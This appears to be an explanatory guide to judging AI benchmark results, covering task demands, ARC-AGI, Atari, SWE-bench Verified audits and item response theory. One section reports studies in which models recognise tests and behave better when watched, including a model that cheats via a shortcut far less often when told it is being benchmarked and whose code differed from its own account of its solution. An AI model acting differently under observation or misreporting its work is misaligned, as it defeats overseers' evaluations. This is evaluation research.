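The OSWorld result in the table is a false failure. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, so the scoring program could fail an agent that had completed the task. Safety filters can have a similar effect. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about tests of Claude Fable 5, explains that a flagged request sent through the developer interface got no answer. Evaluators could pass the request to an older model or count it as a failure. In one firm's tests, the older model was used on about 8% of tasks. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered the score without showing that Fable 5 couldn't do them.

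A test can also require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. A baby may look at the right object when it hears a word, for example, long before it can say the word.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each ability in two ways. In one riddle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the demanding version, the model had to write an answer. In the easier one, Hu and Frank checked which of the two answers the model assigned a higher probability.

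They tested grammar in a similar way, either by asking the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or by comparing the probabilities it gave to each sentence.

The gap between the two versions was larger for smaller models on analogies, word prediction and grammar. The trend on the riddles was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with model size on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one model throughout its training on two of the tasks, and it showed the ability earlier on the easier version. Failure on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability in a small model than in a large one.

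However, lowering a test's demands can create false passes. On the riddles, the small models scored the correct answer slightly higher than the tempting one, but they scored odd answers much higher than either. Their success at choosing between just two answers is therefore little evidence that they could reason through the riddle.

Newer work supports both concerns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a model that couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format, although its probabilities suggested it had the relevant ability. It also notes that people often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) criticises the common practice of testing models on choices between sentences, because young children find such judgements hard, which leaves little to compare the models with. Researchers who study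 children usually count what the children say, and treat a form as learned when a child uses it correctly in at least 90% of the places that require it.

The evaluator should choose the version of the test that fits the claim. If users need written answers, a model that can only recognise the right one has failed for their purposes. Before claiming that a model lacks the knowledge, though, the evaluator has to try the easier version, where the model only has to recognise the right answer.

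### When a model recognises the test

Even a sound test may not predict behaviour in use if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each closed family, the newest model did best. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models recognise a test without being asked, or whether they act on it.

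A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between benchmark questions and messages from real users. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test gave no sign that the model suspected a test. A transcript in which the model voices no suspicion is therefore weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

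The effect seems to depend on what the test measures. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that exam-like wording made GPT-OSS-20B write longer reasoning on maths problems but did not consistently improve its accuracy. The risk is greater when a test measures how a model tends to behave, because the model may behave better when the prompt looks like a test.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison can't establish that suspecting a test made the model act more safely, because it may have suspected a test more often when the danger was obvious and it would have acted safely anyway.

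An experiment that changes only the cue is better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut and added one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

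Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour in another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, so evaluators can't assume that all models react to a recognisable test in the same way. Until they have measured the reaction of the model they are evaluating, a low rate of bad behaviour in such a test may understate the rate in use.

### How to check a result

1. **List the rival explanations.** For a pass, these include a learned shortcut, a flaw in the scoring, memorised test items and help from the harness. For a failure, they include a broken task, a refusal and demands unrelated to the ability.
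2. **Run trivial baselines.** Test an agent that does nothing and one that follows the simplest rule you can think of. Run a known correct solution too, because it should always pass.
3. **Change one feature at a time.** Choose changes for which the rival explanations predict different results. After a failure, remove the extra demands one by one.
4. **Read the transcripts.** Start with hard tasks the system passed and easy ones it failed.

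Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, applied the first and third steps to a famous experiment on conformity. People in the original study judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer, and about a third went along with the group. A model that also goes along with the group may be susceptible to social pressure, may have recognised the experiment, or may be repeating results from its training data. Bose therefore varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the task used the textbook lines or invented material.

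Without the name, the open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed, which rules out a general susceptibility to this kind of pressure. With the name, it conformed in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task and 39.2% on the invented one. This doesn't prove recognition, because the name may have worked as an instruction to conform. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in any version.

The same steps work for a commercial product. Suppose a company tests an agent on 200 refund requests. The agent should grant 140 and refuse 60. It gets 170 right, or 85%, while an agent that does nothing would get 30%. However, all 140 valid requests include a receipt, but only 20 of the 60 invalid ones do. The rule "refund anyone with a receipt" would get 180 right, or 90%, so the agent's score is no evidence that it understands the refund policy.

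The policy also accepts an order in the company's database as proof of purchase. The company can therefore take 50 valid requests that the agent handled correctly and remove the receipts without changing the right answer:

| Version of the 50 requests | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, run again | 47 |
| Customer's message reworded | 46 |
| Receipt removed, order still in the database | 12 |

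The first row shows how much results vary by chance, and the second shows that editing a request does little harm in itself. The agent evidently relies on receipts. The transcripts of the 12 successes may show whether it looked up those orders or granted the refunds for some other reason.

The company should check the agent's actions as well as its explanations. When peralice first read the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations of its solutions made the grader look wrong. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had described.

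## Judging whether older benchmark results can still be used

Evaluators often rely on results that somebody else published years ago. Before using one, they should ask:

- Is the score still true of the system that earned it?
- Does it still support the conclusion that people drew from it?
- Can we compare it with a new score?

An old benchmark score can still be accurate for the model tested without showing why that model beat another. In 2018 and 2019, a series of language models set records on tests such as GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The weights of those models haven't changed, so the scores are still true of them. But the scores don't show that each new design was better than the last, because developers were changing the design, the training text and the computing power all at once, as Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) pointed out in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained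 Language Models*. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, while XLNet, which came out eight months later, was also trained on web pages and news. To find out whether XLNet's design was better, its developers had to train versions of it on BERT's data. Comparing those old scores with a new model's is harder still, because newer models may have had more training on the kinds of task being tested, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K.

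Older results are easier to judge for programmed systems, because researchers can still read the code decades later to see what method produced the score. With a learned system, facts about its training may emerge long after the test and change what we can conclude from the score.

### Equal totals, different failures

An old score is comparable with a new one only if it means the same thing for both systems. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance: the same score reflects the same level of ability in every group compared. For a single test item, it requires that

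P(pass | θ, group) = P(pass | θ)

Systems with the same θ, the ability being measured, should have the same chance of passing an item, whatever group they belong to. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. A higher pass rate in one group is not enough to show it, because that group could simply be more able.

Suppose ten systems search through a library of hand-written rules, and ten others have learned from training puzzles. All twenty attempt the same 40 puzzles, and the table gives the average number solved:

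| Kind of puzzle (10 of each) | Rule library | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from the library | 9 | 6 |
| Two library rules in sequence | 6 | 3 |
| A rule missing from the library but common in the training puzzles | 2 | 7 |
| A rule missing from both | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

The totals are equal only because of the mix of puzzles. If the designers of a second edition replace the ten easiest library puzzles with ten more of the third kind, the averages become 11 and 19, even though nobody's ability has changed.

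Wen-Ding Li and colleagues built two solvers for the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, one that wrote a program for each puzzle and one that predicted the answer grid directly. The direct solver solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program writer solved. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), this overlap rose to 73.5% when the direct solver also trained on each puzzle's examples during the test. Both solvers were language models, so it may also be worth comparing learned systems with each other, not only with programmed ones.

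An evaluator can check for differential item functioning by sorting the systems into bands by total score and comparing the groups' pass rates on each item within a band. This requires item-by-item results from a fair number of systems in each group. The method is slightly circular, because the total score used to measure ability includes the suspect items. Evaluators usually address this by removing the worst items, recalculating the totals and checking again. If most of the test favours one group, this doesn't work, and the evaluator needs evidence of ability from outside the test.

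### ARC-AGI from 2020 to 2026

The ARC-AGI contests are a good test case because they have produced public scores for six years. These are the winning entries' scores on the private puzzles:

| Year | Puzzles | Score | What the entry relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | Hand-written grid operations and a search through their combinations |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | A pretrained language model that trained further on each puzzle's examples |
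| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | The same approach with a smaller model and a great many generated puzzles |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, by Faisal's summary of the year's results |

The 2020 winner, Icecuber, was a programmed system that tried combinations of operations written by a person until one turned every example input into its output. Its score of 20% therefore measured how well those operations covered the hidden puzzles and how many combinations a computer could try in the time allowed. No deep-learning entry in 2020 scored above 1%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

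Chollet and colleagues also found that 49 of the 100 private puzzles were each solved by at least one team in 2020, always by some form of brute-force search. They conclude that a simple search could have scored 49% at the time, which goes a little too far. An entry may submit only two answers per test grid, so combining the teams' successes would require knowing which team's answers to use on each puzzle. Still, a single brute-force entry reached 40% in 2024, so they are right that much of ARC-AGI-1 rewarded computing power. This weakens their conclusion that progress towards general intelligence had stalled, which they drew from the top score's slow rise from 20% to 33% by early 2024. That conclusion could still be right, but only the puzzles that resist search are evidence for it.

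The ARChitects, the winning team in 2024, started from a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each puzzle, their system made altered copies of the examples, fine-tuned the model on them, then predicted the answer. Their score of 53.5% reflects what the model learned in pretraining, from the puzzle-like data its developers added, and during the test. Training during the test mattered a great deal, since no system that predicted answers directly without it scored above 11%.

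All ARC-AGI-1 scores may also be inflated, because four contests used the same 100 private puzzles and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them, each of which reveals a little about the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a substantial risk, but its results suggest that the reuse gave little help to the 2024 winner, the ARChitects' system. That system scored 56.0% on a separate set of 100 puzzles introduced in mid-2024, slightly more than on the private set. Icecuber scored 17.0% on the separate set. With 100 puzzles, each figure has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so neither system did clearly better on the reused set. This comparison assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and the organisers doubted that this was true of some ARC-AGI-1 sets.

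The drop from 53.5% in 2024 to 24.03% in 2025 looks like a decline, but the puzzles had changed. ARC-AGI-2 has larger grids, and most of its puzzles combine several rules. When Chollet and colleagues ran the earlier winners on it, the ARChitects' system scored 2.5% and Icecuber 1.6%. With 120 puzzles, that is about three solved against two. A gap of 39 points on the old test had shrunk to almost nothing on the new one, which is too hard to tell the two systems apart. (The organisers treat any score below 5% as noise.)

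So the 2025 winner did roughly ten times as well as the 2024 winner, although one score comes from the private set and the other from the semi-private set. The organisers matched the sets so that people's average accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point, but that doesn't guarantee the sets are equally hard for a language model.

The cleanest comparison is between 24.03% and 91.25%, because both are scores on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from systems running offline. The improvement is real and has overturned at least one conclusion. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, noted that all kinds of AI systems scored two and a half to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in their ability to combine rules in new ways. Nine months later, four teams had passed 85%. The survey's figures are still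 true of the systems it covered, but the limits were probably not fundamental, since they disappeared within a year.

It is less clear how well the 91.25% score measures adaptation to unfamiliar problems. By 2026 the format had been public for seven years, and developers could generate as many similar puzzles as they liked. Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, gives some idea of where such systems get their knowledge. Several agents built on an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The programs are new, but they draw on the model's existing knowledge of programming and of any puzzles in its training data. However, Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. General pretraining on web text is evidently not necessary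 to beat the 2025 winner's score, though practice on puzzles may be.

Old results for programmed systems can mislead too, because one program's low score doesn't show that its whole approach is hopeless. Icecuber, which uses hand-written search, scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

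### Atari scores and the games that never varied

From 2013 on, many researchers tested reinforcement learning on Atari 2600 games through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment. The original version of the program ran the games deterministically, so the same moves from the start always led to the same result. A system could therefore do well by finding a good sequence of moves and repeating it, without reacting to the screen.

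Marlos Machado and colleagues showed how far this could go in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). They tested the Brute, a method that remembers which sequences of moves have scored well and builds on the best of them. They compared it with DQN, the best-known neural network for Atari, and with Sarsa, a simpler learning method that used hand-designed features of the screen. Each played for 50 million frames:

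| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |

An evaluation from 2015, under different rules, had the Brute ahead of the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues' remedy was "sticky actions", a 25% chance at every step that the game ignores the player's new move and repeats the previous one. A run of 20 moves, each different from the one before, then goes as planned only about once in 315 attempts. A player that watches the screen can correct for this, but the Brute can't, and its performance collapsed.

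They also recommended rules for reporting. Researchers should tune their settings on a few games and then use the same settings on the rest. A game should end when the player has lost all its lives, not when it loses the first. Scores should be averaged over the last 100 games at fixed points in training, so that researchers can't pick the point where the score was highest.

Whether a result from before these rules can still be used depends on the claim it is meant to support. The Brute's scores are still correct, but they are evidence of memorised moves in games that never vary. The evidence is much stronger for DQN's main result, that the same network design with the same settings could learn dozens of games from the screen, although each game needed its own trained network. DQN's developers started each game with a random number of idle moves, which made pure memorisation harder, and the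 networks chose every move based on the screen image. A researcher comparing a new system with DQN's scores should use the results that Machado and colleagues published with sticky actions, because the raw scores from 2015 come from an easier version of the games and were averaged differently.

The claim that these systems were better than people has had a rougher time. Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player:

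score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The human baseline for DQN's Atari scores was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the tester scored 31.8 and DQN scored 401.2. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN reached 1,327%. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed setting 100% at the world record instead. The Breakout record is 864, which lowers DQN's result to 46%. They argue that learning systems were far from solving most of the games by this standard.

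Two years later this was still true of many games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives results on their scale, which caps each game at 200%. Go-Explore, which had trained on 10 billion frames, averaged 71.8%, but its median was only 50.5%. It hit the cap in Alien and scored 1.07% in Asteroids.

Both baselines are reasonable. A tester with two hours' practice represents a competent beginner, while a record holder may have played one game for years. But "superhuman" means something different in each case, and readers of the early papers could easily take it to mean better than any human. We can still use the old claim if we restate it as "better than a games tester after two hours of practice".

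### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in 12 public Python projects. Programmers have already fixed each fault, and the model passes a task if its code passes tests it cannot see. Some tasks turned out to be impossible or unclear, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every leading developer then reported results on this version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company judged whether a model was dangerous partly by its ability to complete such work autonomously.

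In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two problems with the benchmark.

One problem was faulty tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions. A model that fixes the fault but calls its function something else fails. In another task, the description covers one fault, but the tests check for three.

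The other problem was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identification number.

The two problems push scores in opposite directions. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, close to where progress had slowed. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning recalled a parameter from a later version of the software. The hidden tests require that parameter, but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total gain of the previous six months.

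This is good evidence that a difference of a few points near the top means very little. OpenAI's broader conclusion that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the audit doesn't measure how much exposure raised any model's score. It also doesn't undermine the large gains made soon after the benchmark's release, which OpenAI still regards as a strong sign of progress. Because the engineers looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, we can't assume that 59.4% of the other 362 are also faulty.

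An evaluator who has the result for each task can sometimes correct an old score by removing the flawed tasks. Suppose model A passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 flawed ones, and model B passed 390, including two of the flawed ones. A leads by 80% to 78%. Without the flawed tasks, A passed 380 of 418 (90.9%) and B passed 388 (92.8%), so B leads, though only by about two points. An evaluator who has only the totals can't make this correction, and the correction doesn't address contamination in the remaining tasks.

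OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated review with human checks judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

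Some of those broken tasks are too lenient because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves almost 25% with flaws that should mostly make good solutions fail. It is hard to see how a model could score 80.3% with that many flawed tasks. Either many of the flaws are less serious than they sound, or models are getting past them by guessing or remembering what the tests require.

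Anyone who still uses SWE-bench Verified scores also has to check where they came from. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch, a research group, runs its own tests on only 484 of the 500 tasks, so its scores may not be comparable with scores on the full set. It also substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable with each other.

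### Systems that change after the test

People learn more about a test over time, and often the system changes too. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. The o3 that customers could buy the following year scored 53% at its medium setting. All three scores are correct, but the preview's scores would have led customers to expect too much of the released model.

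Regulators of medical devices have had to deal with this more formally. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That is awkward for a learned system whose makers want to retrain it every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

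- **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from additional scanners.
- **A protocol.** It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test the new version and release it, including the results that the new version has to achieve.
- **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

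If a new version misses its targets, the manufacturer shouldn't release it. A change outside the plan, such as using the system to detect another disease, generally needs a new application.

Other evaluators can usefully set the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version's results. Otherwise they may point to whatever has improved. Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some cases falls. Suppose a system that reads scans gets 900 out of 1,000 right, and after retraining it gets 915, with 45 scans going from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The gain is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so it might be chance. But suppose 200 of the scans come from an older type of scanner, and these include 24 of the 30 new errors and only four of the 45 improvements. Accuracy on that scanner has fallen from 90% to 80%, so a hospital that owns one should keep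 the old version.

How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The weights | Everything the old score supported, including each important subgroup |
| The harness, prompt or tools | The complete system in its new setup |
| Only the threshold for raising an alarm | Nothing, if the evaluator saved the system's raw outputs and can recalculate the score |
| The inputs, such as a new scanner | A sample of the new inputs, even though the system is the same |
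| Possibly something, but the supplier doesn't say | A fixed sample of old items at regular intervals, to detect changes |

If developers retest every version on the same items, then after enough updates they will have picked the versions that happen to suit those items. ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles had the same problem. A manufacturer that expects to update often should hold back several test sets and use a fresh one for each important release.

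### Keep, restrict, rerun or drop

An evaluator with an old result should begin by writing down the conclusion it is supposed to support now, which may not be the one in the original paper. The next job is to find out exactly which version of the system, which items and which setup produced the score. Then there are four options:

| What the evaluator finds | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system, items and setup are known, and nothing discovered since affects the conclusion | Keep the result | 24.03% and 91.25% as scores on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
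| The score is sound but supports less than people claimed | Restrict its meaning | DQN as better than a games tester, not better than any human |
| The conclusion needs a comparison, and the system, items or setup have changed | Rerun the test | An Atari method that has never faced sticky actions |
| The items are faulty or contaminated, and nobody can correct the score or repeat the test | Drop the result | The last six points of progress on SWE-bench Verified |

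If rerunning is possible, it is usually better to run the old system on a new test, as the ARC-AGI organisers did with Icecuber and the ARChitects, than to run a new model on an old public test. Running the new model is easy, but it may have trained on the answers. A system whose weights date from before the test can't have seen the items. The new test also has to be easy enough for the old system to score well above zero, or the comparison will show only that the tests differ in difficulty.

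The old system also has to be available. An open model can be run again years later, but a company may withdraw a commercial one within months. Future evaluators may then have only its saved answers to each item.

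## Putting results from different systems and years on one scale

Benchmarks don't last, so evaluators often have to compare an old system with a new one that took a different test. They can still do this if they have the old system's saved answers and the two tests have something in common.

Evaluators replace benchmarks because test items leak and systems improve until most score close to 100%. A score near the ceiling is weak evidence of how able a system is. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model that converts scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, into Epoch AI's index of general capability. A score of 50% locates a system on the index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4 points.

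Scores on a new benchmark aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one, so the winning ARC-AGI score could fall in 2025 even though the winner was better than the previous one. To put both sets of scores on one scale, an evaluator needs items that both old and new systems have attempted, systems that have taken both tests, or a common way of rating how demanding the items are.

### Item response theory

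Examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that a system passes an item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- **θ** is the system's ability.
- **b** is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of passing.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

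If an item has b = 1 and a = 1, systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass it 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. With a = 2, they pass it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, so the item separates the three systems more sharply. When a is negative, better systems fail more often, usually because the answer key is wrong.

The one-parameter version sets a to 1 for every item. The difference θ − b then equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of passing. The unit of this scale is the logit.

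The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. If an evaluator analyses two groups of systems separately, the results are on different scales, and an ability of 1 on one may correspond to 3 on the other.

Items that both groups attempt, called anchors, link the scales. Suppose that systems from 2023 took one test, systems from 2026 took another, and both tests included the same 20 anchors. The evaluator analyzes each group separately with the one-parameter model, setting the group's average ability to 0. The anchors' average difficulty is 0.5 for the older group and −0.7 for the newer one. The anchors haven't changed, so the newer systems must be 1.2 logits more able on average. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty in the newer analysis puts them on the older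 scale. With the two-parameter model, the evaluator also has to stretch or shrink one scale until the anchors' difficulties have the same spread on both.

Using anchors to put results on one scale relies on measurement invariance, meaning an anchor has to be equally hard for an old system and a new one of the same ability. Anchors that leak into training data break that condition.

### How leaked anchors create false progress

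Suppose that accuracy on the anchors rises from 60% to 80% only because the newer systems trained on them. In the one-parameter model, the apparent gain in ability is

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.98 logits

This error is large enough to make a system with a 50% chance on some item look like one with a 73% chance. The evaluator also moves all the new test's items along the scale together with the systems, so every new item will seem 0.98 logits harder than it is. Anyone who later uses those difficulties will carry the error into their own work.

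If only some anchors leaked, the evaluator can find them by comparing each anchor's difficulty in the two groups, because the leaked ones will have become easier relative to the others. With five leaked anchors out of 20, averaging the changes in difficulty would produce about 0.25 logits of false progress, while taking the median change would produce almost none.

If all the anchors leaked to the same extent, they will all have become easier together, just as they would if the systems had improved. The evaluator then needs items that can't have leaked. They can keep half of the anchors secret from the start and compare the gains on the secret and published halves, or they can run some of the old systems alongside the new ones on newly written items. If the new systems lead by 0.98 logits on the anchors but are level with the old ones on the new items, their lead probably comes from having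 seen the anchors.

These checks need many anchor items. If we treat the two results as independent, a rise from 60% to 80% on 20 anchors has a standard error of about 0.72 logits, so it could easily be due to chance. On 100 anchors, the standard error is about 0.32.

Evaluators should replace anchors a few at a time, before they leak. To put the new anchors' difficulties on the old scale, they run the same systems on both sets under the same conditions. Each round of replacement adds some error. If each round has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the total standard error reaches 0.3 logits after nine rounds, so it is worth keeping a few of the original anchors secret for an occasional direct check.

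An independent body can more easily keep test data secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions the set could have included.

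Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions repeatedly, and always gets the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is also about 70%, but with a standard error of 4.6 points, because the model might have scored higher or lower on another 100 questions of the same kind. Anyone who replaces a benchmark's questions with new ones needs the generalized accuracy and its standard error. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

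Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory. This method treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In tests with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower margins of error. Those margins are trustworthy only if the method's additional assumptions hold.

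The method can also show where a score's uncertainty comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the word problems, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question, but their results differed more from one question to the next. On the arguments, their results varied more between repeats and less between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore focus more on adding questions for the first task and adding runs for the second.

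The summary stresses that no single formula suits every evaluation. It asks evaluators to say which accuracy they mean and what they have assumed.

### Joining whole benchmarks

Item response theory normally requires the result for every item, and many developers publish only totals. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by treating each benchmark as if it were one large item:

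score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α_b is shallower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The benchmarks have no items in common, so they are linked through models tested on several of them. If many models score far higher on one benchmark than on another, the second is harder, and the same score on it should count for more. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave the pronoun test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They did not use release dates or computing power in the fit.

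On this scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues checked the result in several ways:

- **Different benchmarks.** They dropped some at random and refitted, 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.
- **A different curve.** A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.
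- **An outside measure.** Capability predicted the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people need for them, with an R² of 0.85. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.)
- **Signs of preparation.** They estimated capability separately from recent benchmarks that major developers had reported results on and from ones they had not. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher, which was not statistically significant.

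The check for preparation is the least convincing. A difference of 0.12 units is more than a fifth of a year's progress at 0.55 units a year, and the test may have been too weak to detect a real difference of that size. General practice on test-like tasks could also raise scores on both sets of benchmarks. Giving the systems equal practice before comparing them would correct for this.

The second check also shows a limit of the scale: if two different curves fit equally well, the data don't settle how far apart two models are, so the order of the models is more certain than the size of the gaps. This uncertainty affects claims about the pace of progress. The method indicates that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

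Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that produces a range of plausible values for each model. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

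The formula also indicates which benchmarks are still useful. Epoch AI gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4. But the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Based on the published slopes, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so only WeirdML leaves much room to measure further improvement.

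Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if its own results have not. Values from different dates may therefore not be comparable, and it is safer to use values from the same release. Developers may also report only their better results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Because the method uses totals, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

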